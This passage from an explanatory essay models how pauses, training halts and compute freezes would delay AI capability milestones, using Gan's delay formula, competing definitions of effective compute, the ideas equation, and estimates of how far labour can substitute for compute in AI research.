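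Gan's equation gives both results and also shows how much the starting date matters. If the company pauses for 12 months at the middle of the capability scale, around month 15, the last milestone arrives 10.6 months late, compared with 5.2 if it pauses at the beginning. It also spends 13.5 months in the upper half of the scale instead of 2.1, but 12 of those months are the pause itself. After the pause, it crosses the upper half in 1.5 months, about half the time it would have taken without a pause.

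For this reason, Calero prefers restrictions that let capability rise slowly throughout the window, such as a limit on research compute that increases over time. These restrictions also require less precise timing than a pause, which is useful because nobody knows exactly where the window begins.

Others also favor saving the delay for later. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in the transition, when going too fast is riskier and AI systems could help with safety research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) finds that under many assumptions the best strategy is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly.

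### Restarting at the old pace

The company can choose not to use its extra speed. After a 12-month pause it has four times as much compute, so it can match its old research effort with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. If it keeps to that share, it reaches every milestone exactly 12 months late and spends as long at each capability level as it would have without the pause. Gan calls this a replay.

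The delay is intermediate if the company resumes with an intermediate share of its compute. With 25% after a 12-month pause, for example, the milestone due in month 18 arrives 8.4 months late. The same reasoning applies without a pause. In the companion paper on compute allocation, Gan calculates that cutting the research share from 50% to 25% throughout the scenario delays the scenario's end by 4.1 months, or by 7.5 months if compute doesn't grow.

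In this model, the recovered fraction depends partly on the rules that apply after the pause. A company with competitors has little reason to hold back voluntarily, so a full replay would probably need a rule that stays in force after the pause ends.

Such a rule would have to be much stricter after a long pause. A replay allows 3.1% of compute for capability research after two years, and 0.05% after five. Violations would also become more tempting. Calero argues that as unused potential accumulates, more actors have the means to go beyond the permitted level of capability, and each would gain more by doing so.

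In the paper on international agreements, Gan estimates how quickly a violation could succeed. In the main example, a rival country starts six months behind and secretly resumes research during a joint pause. It needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level of capability if it resumes on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waits two years, because its compute keeps growing in the meantime.

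Replays also affect the argument for late pauses. In Gan's baseline risk calculation, a pause followed by a replay reduces the danger most when it comes at the very start, because what safety researchers learn during the pause makes every later model safer.

### Whether compute would keep growing

All of the recovery in the formula comes from compute that the company adds during the pause. If its compute stayed constant for those 12 months and then resumed its usual growth, every later milestone would arrive 12 months late.

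Gan assumes that a pause doesn't affect the growth of compute. This is plausible for a short pause. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, and the company could use the new chips to serve customers during the pause. But if the company ends a 12-month pause with half the compute it would otherwise have had, the milestone due in month 18 arrives 8.4 months late instead of 5.2.

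The assumption is much weaker for a five-year pause, which outlasts most existing orders. Calero expects hardware to improve at its usual pace during a six-month pause, but not during five years of limits on research compute. Slower capability gains would reduce demand for chips, which would eventually slow hardware progress too, because chipmakers learn by producing at scale.

Suppose existing orders keep compute growing for the first two years of a five-year pause, after which it stops growing until research resumes. The company restarts at four times its old research speed instead of 32 times. The milestone due in month 18 arrives 48.5 months late, and the recovered fraction falls from 28% to 19%.

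Compute growth might also slow even without a pause. Whitfill and colleagues are unsure whether compute will keep growing at current rates through 2030. In one projection, Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed for further expansion. A slowdown lengthens the delay caused by a pause, because the company misses research while compute is growing fast and has to make it up while compute is growing more slowly. For example, if compute quadruples in the first year and then doubles each year, a 12-month pause delays the milestone by 6.6 months.

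### Whether more compute would keep speeding up research

The elasticity of 0.5 is also an assumption. In the companion paper, Gan varies it from 0.3 to 1. With compute still growing fourfold a year, a 12-month pause delays the milestone due in month 18 by 7.0 months at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 2.8 months at an elasticity of 1. The delay is shorter at higher elasticities because the company gains more from the chips it has added.

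Gan also assumes the elasticity stays the same however much compute the company has. This is a modest assumption for a 12-month pause, after which the company has four times as much compute. After five years, it has 1,024 times as much, and the equation predicts research will be 32 times as fast. But some research has to happen in sequence, and the equation has no separate term for the people who plan experiments and interpret the results. If the elasticity falls as compute grows, the equation overstates the recovery, especially after long pauses.

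Gan also assumes that the company returns to full research on the first day after the pause. If it needs three months to reassemble teams and restart its systems, the effect is the same as lengthening the pause by three months. For a 12-month pause, the delay to the milestone due in month 18 rises from 5.2 to 6.9 months. The delay to the next milestone rises from 12 to 15 months, which is longer than the official pause.

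After a long pause, the larger problem is how fast Gan's equation lets the company advance. After a five-year pause, it has the company complete 18 months of progress in 29 days, although a single large training run can take longer than that. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* includes practical delays that limit the speed of catch-up, but Gan's equation has no such limit. If the 18 months of progress took at least six months, the milestone would arrive 48 months late instead of 43. The same minimum wouldn't affect a 12-month pause, because the company would already need 11.2 months to make that progress.

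These corrections all lengthen the delay, but correcting one other assumption would shorten it. Gan assumes the company does no capability research during the pause, and a real halt would probably be less complete. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company that keeps using 10% of its usual research compute still works at 32% of its usual speed. A 12-month pause that allows this much research delays the milestone due in month 18 by 3.7 months instead of 5.2. A halt to large training runs alone would leave much more research going, so Gan's formula probably overstates the delay from such a halt.

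## Whether better algorithms improve models already trained

Gan's formula describes a company that stops all research. If the company stops only its training runs, its researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the delay depends on whether those algorithms improve the models it has already trained. Suppose researchers discover a more efficient training method in month 6 of a 12-month halt. The company can't train anything with it until month 12, but some forecasting models count it as a gain in capability from the day it is discovered.

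### Two definitions of effective compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a retroactive definition, E = A × C, where A is the quality of today's algorithms and C is all the training compute spent so far. When A doubles, E doubles too, as if the company had repeated all its past training with the new methods.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project replaced it in order to study a lasting tenfold cut in compute. In the revised version, better algorithms raise the value only of compute that the company spends from then on:

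dE/dt = K × A

Under a forward-only definition, effective compute is a running total that weights each operation by the quality of the algorithms the company was using at the time. Later improvements in algorithms don't change the weight of earlier operations.

The AI Futures Project describes two older models as retroactive as well, but those models' equations are closer to the forward-only version. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, multiplies software quality by the compute in the largest single training run, not by all past training. Better algorithms therefore make the next run more valuable, if there is one. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of AI and the economy, adds effective compute to the largest training run as developers spend it. GATE does let better software improve all existing hardware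 at once, since old chips can run new algorithms, but this does not update models already trained with older methods.

When training compute and algorithms both grow steadily, as they normally do, E grows at the same rate under either definition, so we can't tell from past trends which is right. The two definitions diverge when training stops or drops suddenly.

### A 12-month halt under each definition

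Suppose algorithms improve fourfold a year and training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with worldwide sales of AI chips, so effective compute grows tenfold a year. Suppose developers then stop training for 12 months while algorithms keep improving at the same rate. When training resumes, developers use as much compute as they would have without the pause.

Under the retroactive definition, capability quadruples during the halt even though nobody trains anything. Developers would normally take 7.2 months to make that much progress. Under the forward-only definition, capability stays flat for 12 months and then grows ten times as fast as usual, because developers are adding effective compute at ten times the old rate to a model that is no better than it was a year earlier. Growth slows toward its normal rate as the model improves.

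| Milestone due without the halt | Delay, retroactive definition | Delay, forward-only definition |
|---|---|---|
| Almost at once | almost none | 12 months |
| Month 3 | 2.0 months | 9.4 months |
| Month 6 | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Month 12 | 3.3 months | 3.3 months |
| Month 18 | 2.0 months | 1.3 months |
| Month 24 | 1.3 months | 0.4 months |

These delays are arithmetic from the two equations, not results that the AI Futures Project has published.

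The choice of definition matters most for capabilities that were due soon. A capability due in month 3 arrives in month 5, during the halt, under the retroactive definition, and in month 12.4 under the forward-only one. For a capability due in month 12, the two definitions happen to give the same arrival date.

Beyond that point, the retroactive definition gives the longer delay, even though it lets capability grow during the halt, because later algorithms would also have improved the training that developers skipped. A year of missing compute leaves a gap in C, and later algorithms multiply that gap along with everything else. Under the forward-only definition, the skipped training would have used the algorithms of its time, so it soon becomes small compared with what developers can do using better ones.

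### Making up the missed training

Under the forward-only definition, a milestone requires a fixed total of effective compute, just as it requires a fixed amount of research in Gan's model. Gan's formula for the delay therefore applies, but with γ as the growth rate of K × A (the effective compute that developers would normally add per year) instead of research capacity.

We can check the figure for month 12 by setting effective compute to 1 at the start of the halt. Without the halt, it would have reached 10 a year later, so developers have to make up 9 units. They restart at ten times their old rate, and that rate keeps growing, so this takes them 3.3 months instead of a year. The formula gives this delay as log₁₀(1.9), or 0.28 years.

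At the current central rates, K × A grows 50-fold a year and the same milestone arrives 2.1 months late. In Gan's research halt, the milestone arrives 7.0 months late. Gan's company restarts with more chips but no new ideas, and its research capacity has only doubled.

The short delay therefore depends on both factors growing throughout the halt. The next table uses the same tenfold example and month 12 milestone, but changes what happens during the halt. After the restart, every input grows at its usual rate.

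| During the 12-month halt | Delay |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve, and training compute restarts on its old trend | 3.3 months |
| Algorithms improve, but training compute restarts from its old level | 6.1 months |
| Algorithms stand still, but training compute restarts on its old trend | 8.0 months |
| Algorithms stand still, and training compute restarts from its old level | 12 months |
| Developers cut training by 90% instead of stopping it, and everything else stays on trend | 3.1 months |

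In this model, a small amount of continued training helps little. In the last row, developers keep a tenth of their training and recover only a week more than they would after a complete halt.

With γ constant, a milestone due on the day a halt ends is never more than 3.6 months late in the tenfold example, even if the halt lasts for years. That seems too short a delay for a long halt, because a constant γ means that researchers keep improving algorithms at full speed without training any large models. The estimate also leaves out the help that researchers get from better AI, which doesn't cancel out here as it does in Gan's research halt. Researchers keep working during a training halt, but with older models than they would otherwise have had, so algorithms probably improve more slowly and the delay grows.

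### A lasting tenfold cut

The AI Futures Project developed the forward-only version because the retroactive one handles a lasting cut badly. Suppose a company permanently loses 90% of the compute it uses for experiments, AI researchers and training. With E = A × C, there are two ways to represent the loss:

- Reduce C tenfold. Capability then drops by an order of magnitude overnight, as if the company had lost its best model. This overstates the slowdown, because the company still has that model and can go on improving it.
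- Leave C alone and let it grow more slowly. Capability then keeps growing about as fast as algorithms improve. At the current central rates, and before any effect on research, that is 1.0 order of magnitude a year instead of 1.7. This understates the slowdown, because the company needs compute to train models with its new algorithms and has only a tenth as much.

The forward-only equation avoids both problems. In it, the growth rate of capability is r = K × A / E. When the company loses 90% of its compute, K falls tenfold while A and E stay the same, so r falls tenfold at once.

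It then partly recovers. If a is the growth rate of algorithms and K stays constant at its new level, r changes according to

dr/dt = r × (a − r)

If algorithms improve faster than capability grows, r rises until the two rates are equal. In the long run, the cut therefore slows capability growth by the same factor as it slows algorithmic progress.

To find that factor, the AI Futures Project assumes that algorithms improve at the rate a = R / A^β. R is research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Now compare two companies at the same level of capability, one with its full compute and one with a tenth of it. Neither company's compute is growing. The derivation has three steps:

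1. The cut reduces research effort by a factor k. The slowdown N, meaning how many times longer each step takes, is N = k × (A_cut / A_full)^β. The second factor appears because the company with less compute may have better algorithms at this level of capability, and so may find further improvements harder.
2. Once growth has settled, K × A / E equals a in both companies. With a tenth of the compute and growth N times slower, the smaller company must have algorithms 10/N times as good to be at the same level.
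3. Substituting this ratio gives N = k × (10/N)^β, or

N^(1+β) = k × 10^β

If ideas don't get harder to find, β is zero and N equals k, so progress slows only as much as research effort falls. If they get harder extremely quickly, N approaches 10. The company then can't make up for its missing compute with better algorithms, so compute limits its progress.

In an intermediate case, research effort responds to compute with an elasticity of 0.5, the value in Gan's scenario, so a tenfold cut in compute reduces effort 3.2-fold. If β is 1, the slowdown N is the square root of 31.6, or 5.6. It combines the 3.2-fold drop in effort with a 1.8-fold increase in difficulty, because at each level of capability the smaller company has algorithms 1.8 times as good as the larger one's, which makes its next improvement 1.8 times as hard. The slowdown is 4.6-fold if β is 0.5 and 6.8-fold if β is 2.

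### The simulated slowdown

The AI Futures Project also put the forward-only equation into its full model and simulated the cut many times with different parameters. The median slowdown was about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. At the median, two milestones a year apart with full compute would be about six years apart after the cut.

This slowdown is relative to a company that keeps all its compute but adds no more. It would be larger relative to a company whose compute keeps growing.

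Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. The faster algorithms have improved for a given growth in research effort, the more slowly ideas must be getting harder to find, which implies a lower β and a smaller slowdown. The other main input is how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, which the AI Futures Project estimated by polling AI researchers.

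The timing of the cut matters less. With the other parameters at their median values, the slowdown ranged from 5.2 to about 6, depending on the company's level of capability when it lost its compute. In simulations of a cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown fell to about 5. Human researchers do more of the work at that stage, and a cut in compute doesn't reduce their number. Later, compute for experiments limits research much more tightly.

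A company could probably reduce the effect of losing compute by changing how it divides what remains. The AI Futures Project assumes that it cuts compute for experiments, AI researchers and training in equal proportion. But the model also treats all training as one continuous run that never has to restart, which understates the damage from the cut.

A temporary cut causes less delay, because the company can catch up when its compute returns. During the cut, though, capability grows at first at only a tenth of its previous rate and later at about a sixth, so a year under the cut yields between one and two months of progress at the previous rate.

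### What a trained model can still gain

The forward-only definition describes training more realistically. Taken literally, the retroactive one allows very large gains with no further training. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do practically all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and those improvements applied fully to past training, existing models that could do a fifth of the tasks would be able to do practically all of them four years later.

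But the forward-only definition leaves out improvements that need no training. Developers can give a finished model better tools and instructions, or more computation each time it works on a problem. A chess program plays better if it has longer to search, and a language model can write many candidate solutions and keep the best one.

*GATE* includes a formula for this last kind of gain. If developers multiply the compute a model uses at run time by ι, the model performs as if its training compute had been ι^(1/m) times as large, where m is between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP that uses 100 times as much compute per task performs like one trained on 10³¹ FLOP. At current rates, effective compute grows tenfold in about seven months.

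These gains are limited, however. Most single techniques can replace only one or two orders of magnitude of training compute, and combinations rarely replace more than a few. When a task is too complex for the trained model, more thinking time doesn't help, and developers have to train a larger one. The extra computation also costs money on every task. A company might pay a hundred times more to solve a difficult research problem, but not to answer ordinary questions.

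Further training of existing models falls between the two definitions. A halt might ban large runs but still allow developers to fine-tune, or train a finished model a little more on new data. Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked in a September post on an online forum, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, how much progress would continue under such a rule. In the post's example, a team could use perhaps 1% of a model's original training compute each year to update it, and could freely improve the software and working practices around it.

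The two definitions give very different answers for the fine-tuning. Suppose algorithms improve tenfold a year:

| Time since large runs stopped | Gain in effective compute, retroactive | Gain in effective compute, forward-only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold | 4% |
| 3 years | about 1,000-fold | 5-fold |

A gain of 4% is worth about four days of normal progress. This estimate is probably too low, because the forward-only equation treats all training compute alike. Developers can aim a little extra training at a specific weakness, such as a type of programming task the model often gets wrong, and gain more than they would from the same amount of general training. But a thousandfold gain would require almost every new idea to work on a model already trained.

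Many better algorithms don't improve models that are already trained. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer changed the structure of the network, so developers couldn't apply it to an LSTM they had already trained and had to train a new model. Training a new model takes time even without a pause. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists the months needed to train each new generation as one of the two main obstacles to very fast progress on a fixed supply of compute.

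Having to train new models from scratch to benefit from better algorithms matters much less after a pause than under a lasting cut in compute. In the example with tenfold growth, if developers have to discard the old model when a 12-month halt ends, the milestone due in month 12 arrives 3.6 months late instead of 3.3. The difference is small because the old model contains only a small part of the effective compute they now need. A company left with a tenth of its former compute is much worse off. If its algorithms used to improve tenfold a year and now improve about twofold, it needs two years just to train a new model as good as the one it has.

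### Gains without larger training runs

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, observed that models had improved considerably over the previous year while training compute grew little. Ho thought better data was the most likely explanation. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often artificial data, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practice tasks.

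This is good evidence about a freeze on the size of training runs, under which developers could keep training new models with better data. It is much weaker evidence about a complete halt, because almost all of the improvement came from models that developers had newly trained or trained further.

Small training runs can also reproduce capabilities that once needed large ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. Under a ban on large runs, training small models this way would help companies with weaker models catch up, but DistilBERT didn't surpass BERT.

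Post-training is more relevant, since developers can apply it to a model they already have. Its contribution is hard to measure, and Ho notes that existing estimates of software progress don't fully capture it. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* cites two estimates of software's share of AI progress that give a rough idea of its size. The figure from Epoch AI's website is 35%. Ho's informal estimate is about 50%, which is higher because it includes post-training improvements. If the two figures are otherwise comparable, post-training accounts for nearly half of all software progress. It is unknown how much of that developers could have added to older models without first training a better base model.

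Even moderate gains of this kind would shorten the delay for capabilities due early in a halt. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, half an order of magnitude equals six months of growth. If developers could improve existing models by that much through post-training, tools and extra run-time compute, they could reach the milestones expected in the first six months of the halt before it ends. This would take more post-training than a strict halt allows, and it would work only for capabilities that don't depend on a new base model.

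## How far algorithms improve while compute is held down

Most of the delay estimates so far assume that researchers keep finding better algorithms at the usual rate during a pause. But researchers learn which ideas work by training models, usually much smaller ones than those their companies release. These trials use most of a developer's research compute, and the compute they use is called experiment compute, X. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments in 2024 and the rest for final training runs. If a pause stops X from growing, algorithms will probably improve more slowly.

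### The ideas equation

Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The left side is how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. On the right, λ measures how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling experiment compute doubles progress. If λ is lower, some of the extra experiments duplicate each other.

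β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed amount of experiment compute improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, algorithms improve by the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks over time.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to X^λ / A^β. For this to stay constant, experiment compute has to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Whitfill and colleagues show that algorithmic growth settles at the rate where the two balance:

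growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of X

If algorithms improve faster than this, difficulty rises faster than compute can offset it, and progress slows. Progress speeds up if they improve more slowly. With β at 1 and algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, half of any gap between the actual rate and this one closes in about seven months.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about 1, because algorithms, research staff and experiment compute have all grown roughly threefold a year. Whatever the ratio, halving the growth of experiment compute eventually halves the growth of algorithms.

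Whitfill and colleagues treat experiment compute as the only input to research. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster without more chips.

### When experiment compute stops growing

Suppose algorithms normally improve at a continuous rate g, and X then stops growing. Only A changes from that point on, and each 1% improvement in A lowers the growth rate by β%. After t years, the growth rate has fallen to

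g / (1 + βgt)

An improvement of 3.5-fold a year corresponds to a g of 1.25. If β is 1, algorithms improve by a fixed 1.25 units a year from a starting level of 1:

- After one year they are 2.25 times as good, instead of 3.5 times. Counted in orders of magnitude, researchers have made 65% of the usual gains.
- After five years they are 7.25 times as good, instead of about 520 times, which is 32% of the usual gains. The fifth year alone brings only 15% of a normal year's progress.

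A constant share w, as in the simplest formula for the delay, is therefore too generous for long freezes. The share also depends on β and on how fast algorithms were improving before the freeze:

| β | Share kept, 3.5× a year: one-year freeze | Five-year freeze | Share kept, 10× a year: one-year freeze | Five-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 45% | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 65% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
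| 2 | 50% | 21% | 37% | 14% |

Faster algorithmic progress means a smaller share survives, because researchers reach the harder ideas sooner.

The algorithmic gains made during a freeze don't all last. Suppose the compute used for training runs and experiments stops growing for 12 months, then resumes growing from the same level. Researchers restart with better algorithms than they previously had at that level of compute, so their next improvements are harder to find. This head start shrinks until algorithms are almost a full year behind where they would have been without the freeze. If compute instead returns to its old trend as soon as the freeze ends, researchers can run many more experiments than before and catch up quickly.

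The next table shows the resulting delays if β is 1, algorithms normally improve 3.5-fold a year, and training runs normally grow fivefold a year. During the freeze, developers keep training new models, but their training runs stay the same size.

| Milestone due without the freeze | Delay if compute returns to trend at once | Delay if compute resumes from its old level |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
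| Month 12 | 1.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Month 24 | 0.4 months | 11.6 months |

These delays are calculated from the ideas equation and are not published forecasts. At the same growth rates, the constant-growth formula gives a 6.8-month delay for distant milestones if compute resumes from its old level. Most of the catch-up in that formula comes from improvements in algorithms, and the ideas equation removes nearly all of that contribution.

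By contrast, if only large training runs are banned, companies keep adding chips for experiments, so X grows as before and, in this model, algorithms improve at their full rate. Companies could also run experiments on the chips they had reserved for final training runs, which would raise experiment compute by 11% at OpenAI's 2024 proportions. Even if λ and β are both 1, an extra 11% for a year would add only about three weeks of algorithmic progress.

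### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the part of their model that links compute to capability. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organization METR. An AI's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%.

In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C. Time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. If algorithmic progress has followed compute growth, each doubling of effective compute must have multiplied the time horizon by about the same factor. Models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute should then lie on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for different families of models.

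The test used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For most of the 30 data points, Whitfill and colleagues estimated time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups, although the trend levelled off for the largest models.

One possible reason is that Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of data, so some used their training compute more efficiently than others. After Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the R² rose to 0.949. A slightly curved line fitted better, with an R² of 0.972, so the returns to compute may be falling.

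The corrected slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. At that slope, growth in training compute explains only part of the growth in time horizons. If algorithms account for the rest, they improve 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. With β at 1, a one-year freeze would keep 77% of normal algorithmic gains if the rate is 1.9-fold and 42% if it is 37-fold.

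The results fit the model over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider them decisive. The results also provide little evidence about the effects of a freeze. All the models in a family use the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether researchers would find fewer new algorithms if experiment compute stopped growing.

### Adding human researchers

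In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour, L, to the equation, so research effort becomes X^(1−α) × L^α, where α is the weight on labour. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated an α of about 0.67 for OpenAI and a λ/β of about 0.95. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year.

With these values, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. Labour has twice the weight of compute in research but has little effect on the total, because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute and because a slowdown in compute also limits training runs, which hiring can't replace.

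Labour matters more when algorithms are considered alone. If compute normally grows fivefold a year, the same values imply that halving its growth slows algorithmic progress by about 31%. If compute stops growing but hiring continues, algorithmic growth settles at 37% of its normal rate instead of fading toward zero, or at 54% if staff grows 2.5-fold a year. The 54% figure may be closer for the industry, since Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of two- to threefold staff growth at leading developers from 2023 to 2025.

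Whether hiring would continue is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues think slowdowns in compute and hiring would probably happen together, because the same investment pays for both. If a government froze compute, investors might still be willing to pay for more researchers, but only if they expected the freeze to end.

### How much compute discoveries have needed

The ideas equation treats experiments as interchangeable units of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines individual discoveries instead. It lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the original research took.

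Developers could have made about half of the 36 algorithmic innovations under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways to do the same calculations. The experiments for the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which is less than a ten-millionth of the compute that trained Grok 4.

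But among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continues, the median innovation of this kind will need about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which is 1% to 10% of the compute used to train a leading model in 2025. A company whose compute was frozen at a 2025 level could therefore keep running typical experiments for years, but fewer of them each year, which is the effect the ideas equation describes.

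Barnett counted only the compute in published papers. He left out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI, so the true requirements were probably higher. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

Counting discoveries also gives each one the same weight. Researchers who kept finding half of all innovations could lose most of the progress or very little, depending on which half they missed.

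### Whether new algorithms help at the old scale

The Transformer took little compute to discover, but most of its benefit came later, when developers trained much larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that algorithms became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 for developers whose training runs kept growing. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more as training runs grow: the switch to the Transformer and a better division of compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling.

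For a developer held at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period could have been only about 20-fold, or 37% of the larger gain when both are measured in orders of magnitude.

Under a compute freeze, some measured algorithmic progress would stop even if researchers were as inventive as before. The paper illustrates this with a series of Transformers that differ only in training compute. Their apparent algorithmic efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against the older LSTM design, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The 63% gain depends on growing compute, so it would end as soon as compute stopped growing.

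A ban on large training runs might also make it harder to discover algorithms whose advantages grow with scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller in small experiments, so researchers limited to those might have missed its potential.

Earlier work found that gains from better algorithms depended much less on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to data on existing language models and found that almost all of the progress came from improvements that helped equally at every scale. The newer paper compares designs directly under controlled conditions, so it provides stronger evidence that the gains depend on scale, though not of how strong that dependence is at large scale.

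*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives another rough estimate, based on image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 16 months when researchers measured progress at a fixed level of capability, and every nine months in an estimate that didn't hold capability fixed. On that comparison, a developer at a fixed scale gets about 56% of the measured progress.

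If these shares applied on top of the slower rate of discovery, a one-year freeze would preserve between a quarter and a little over a third of normal algorithmic gains, instead of 65%. This estimate may count some of the loss twice, and 10¹⁶ FLOP is far below the scale at which any leading company would be frozen.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless until training compute catches up with them. During a freeze, capability would stop improving however many ideas researchers found. Those ideas would become useful as compute grew afterward, and if compute returned to trend at once, the company would recover all the lost progress. Dependence on scale therefore slows progress during a freeze but can make the later catch-up larger.

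They also suggest that the historical pattern might not hold. Companies kept scaling up, which may be why researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute stayed fixed for long enough, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A short pause gives them little time to change direction, so this argument applies mainly to freezes of several years.

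Epoch AI suspects that better training data accounts for most software progress, and companies could continue to buy or produce data while their experiment compute was frozen. They would still need some compute to find out which data helps.

### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and companies can run more of them without hiring anyone. If this extra labour can replace experiments, freezing compute will slow algorithmic progress much less than the ideas equation suggests.

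Researchers usually frame the dispute in terms of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, research speed has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour increases and compute stays fixed, using a standard economic formula that gives the two equal weight.

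| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |

Epoch AI has argued that compute could be a tight constraint, citing an estimated elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes that comparison. It argues that the manufacturing evidence covers roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, not thousandfold ones, and the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. It adds that AI researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop them sooner. Forethought considers an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 most likely.

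A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applied the ceiling argument in reverse, holding staff fixed and varying compute. If today's AI companies had all their staff but only an abacus, a low σ would imply that switching to modern chips could make research only about four times as fast. This is a good objection to applying the formula over enormous ranges, but it doesn't show what σ is for the smaller changes a pause might bring.

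If AI labour grows tenfold, research speeds up 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold across the estimates in the table. The estimates diverge widely only when labour grows a thousandfold or more, so the disagreement may matter less than it seems for a pause of a year or two.

The most direct attempt to measure σ gave two incompatible estimates. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute as relative prices changed. If research progress depends on total research compute, σ is 2.58, and labour replaces compute easily. If it depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, σ is about zero, and extra labour is nearly useless without more experiments.

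If the first answer is right, a company could offset a compute freeze by adding researchers, human or AI. If the second is right, extra researchers would not help, but the freeze might not reduce the number of useful experiments either. Davidson and Houlden point out that experiments close to the size of training runs need more compute as those runs grow, so rising compute has not increased the number of such experiments that researchers can run. If training runs and experiment compute both stopped growing, that number would stay the same.

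Neither estimate is reliable. The study has 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research compute on experiments suggests a much higher ratio. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio was constant, but it could invalidate both estimates if the true ratio changed over time. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate needs experiments, because the existing evidence is weaker than most people realize.

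AI researchers' guesses suggest that compute matters less than many models assume. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, researchers thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. With the elasticity of 0.5 in Gan's scenario, they would progress 68% more slowly.

### Feedback from better AI

The formula behind the table describes research at a single moment and, as *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out, leaves out how discoveries accumulate. Better algorithms let a company run more experiments and more AI researchers on the same chips. Whether progress slows during a freeze depends on whether this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

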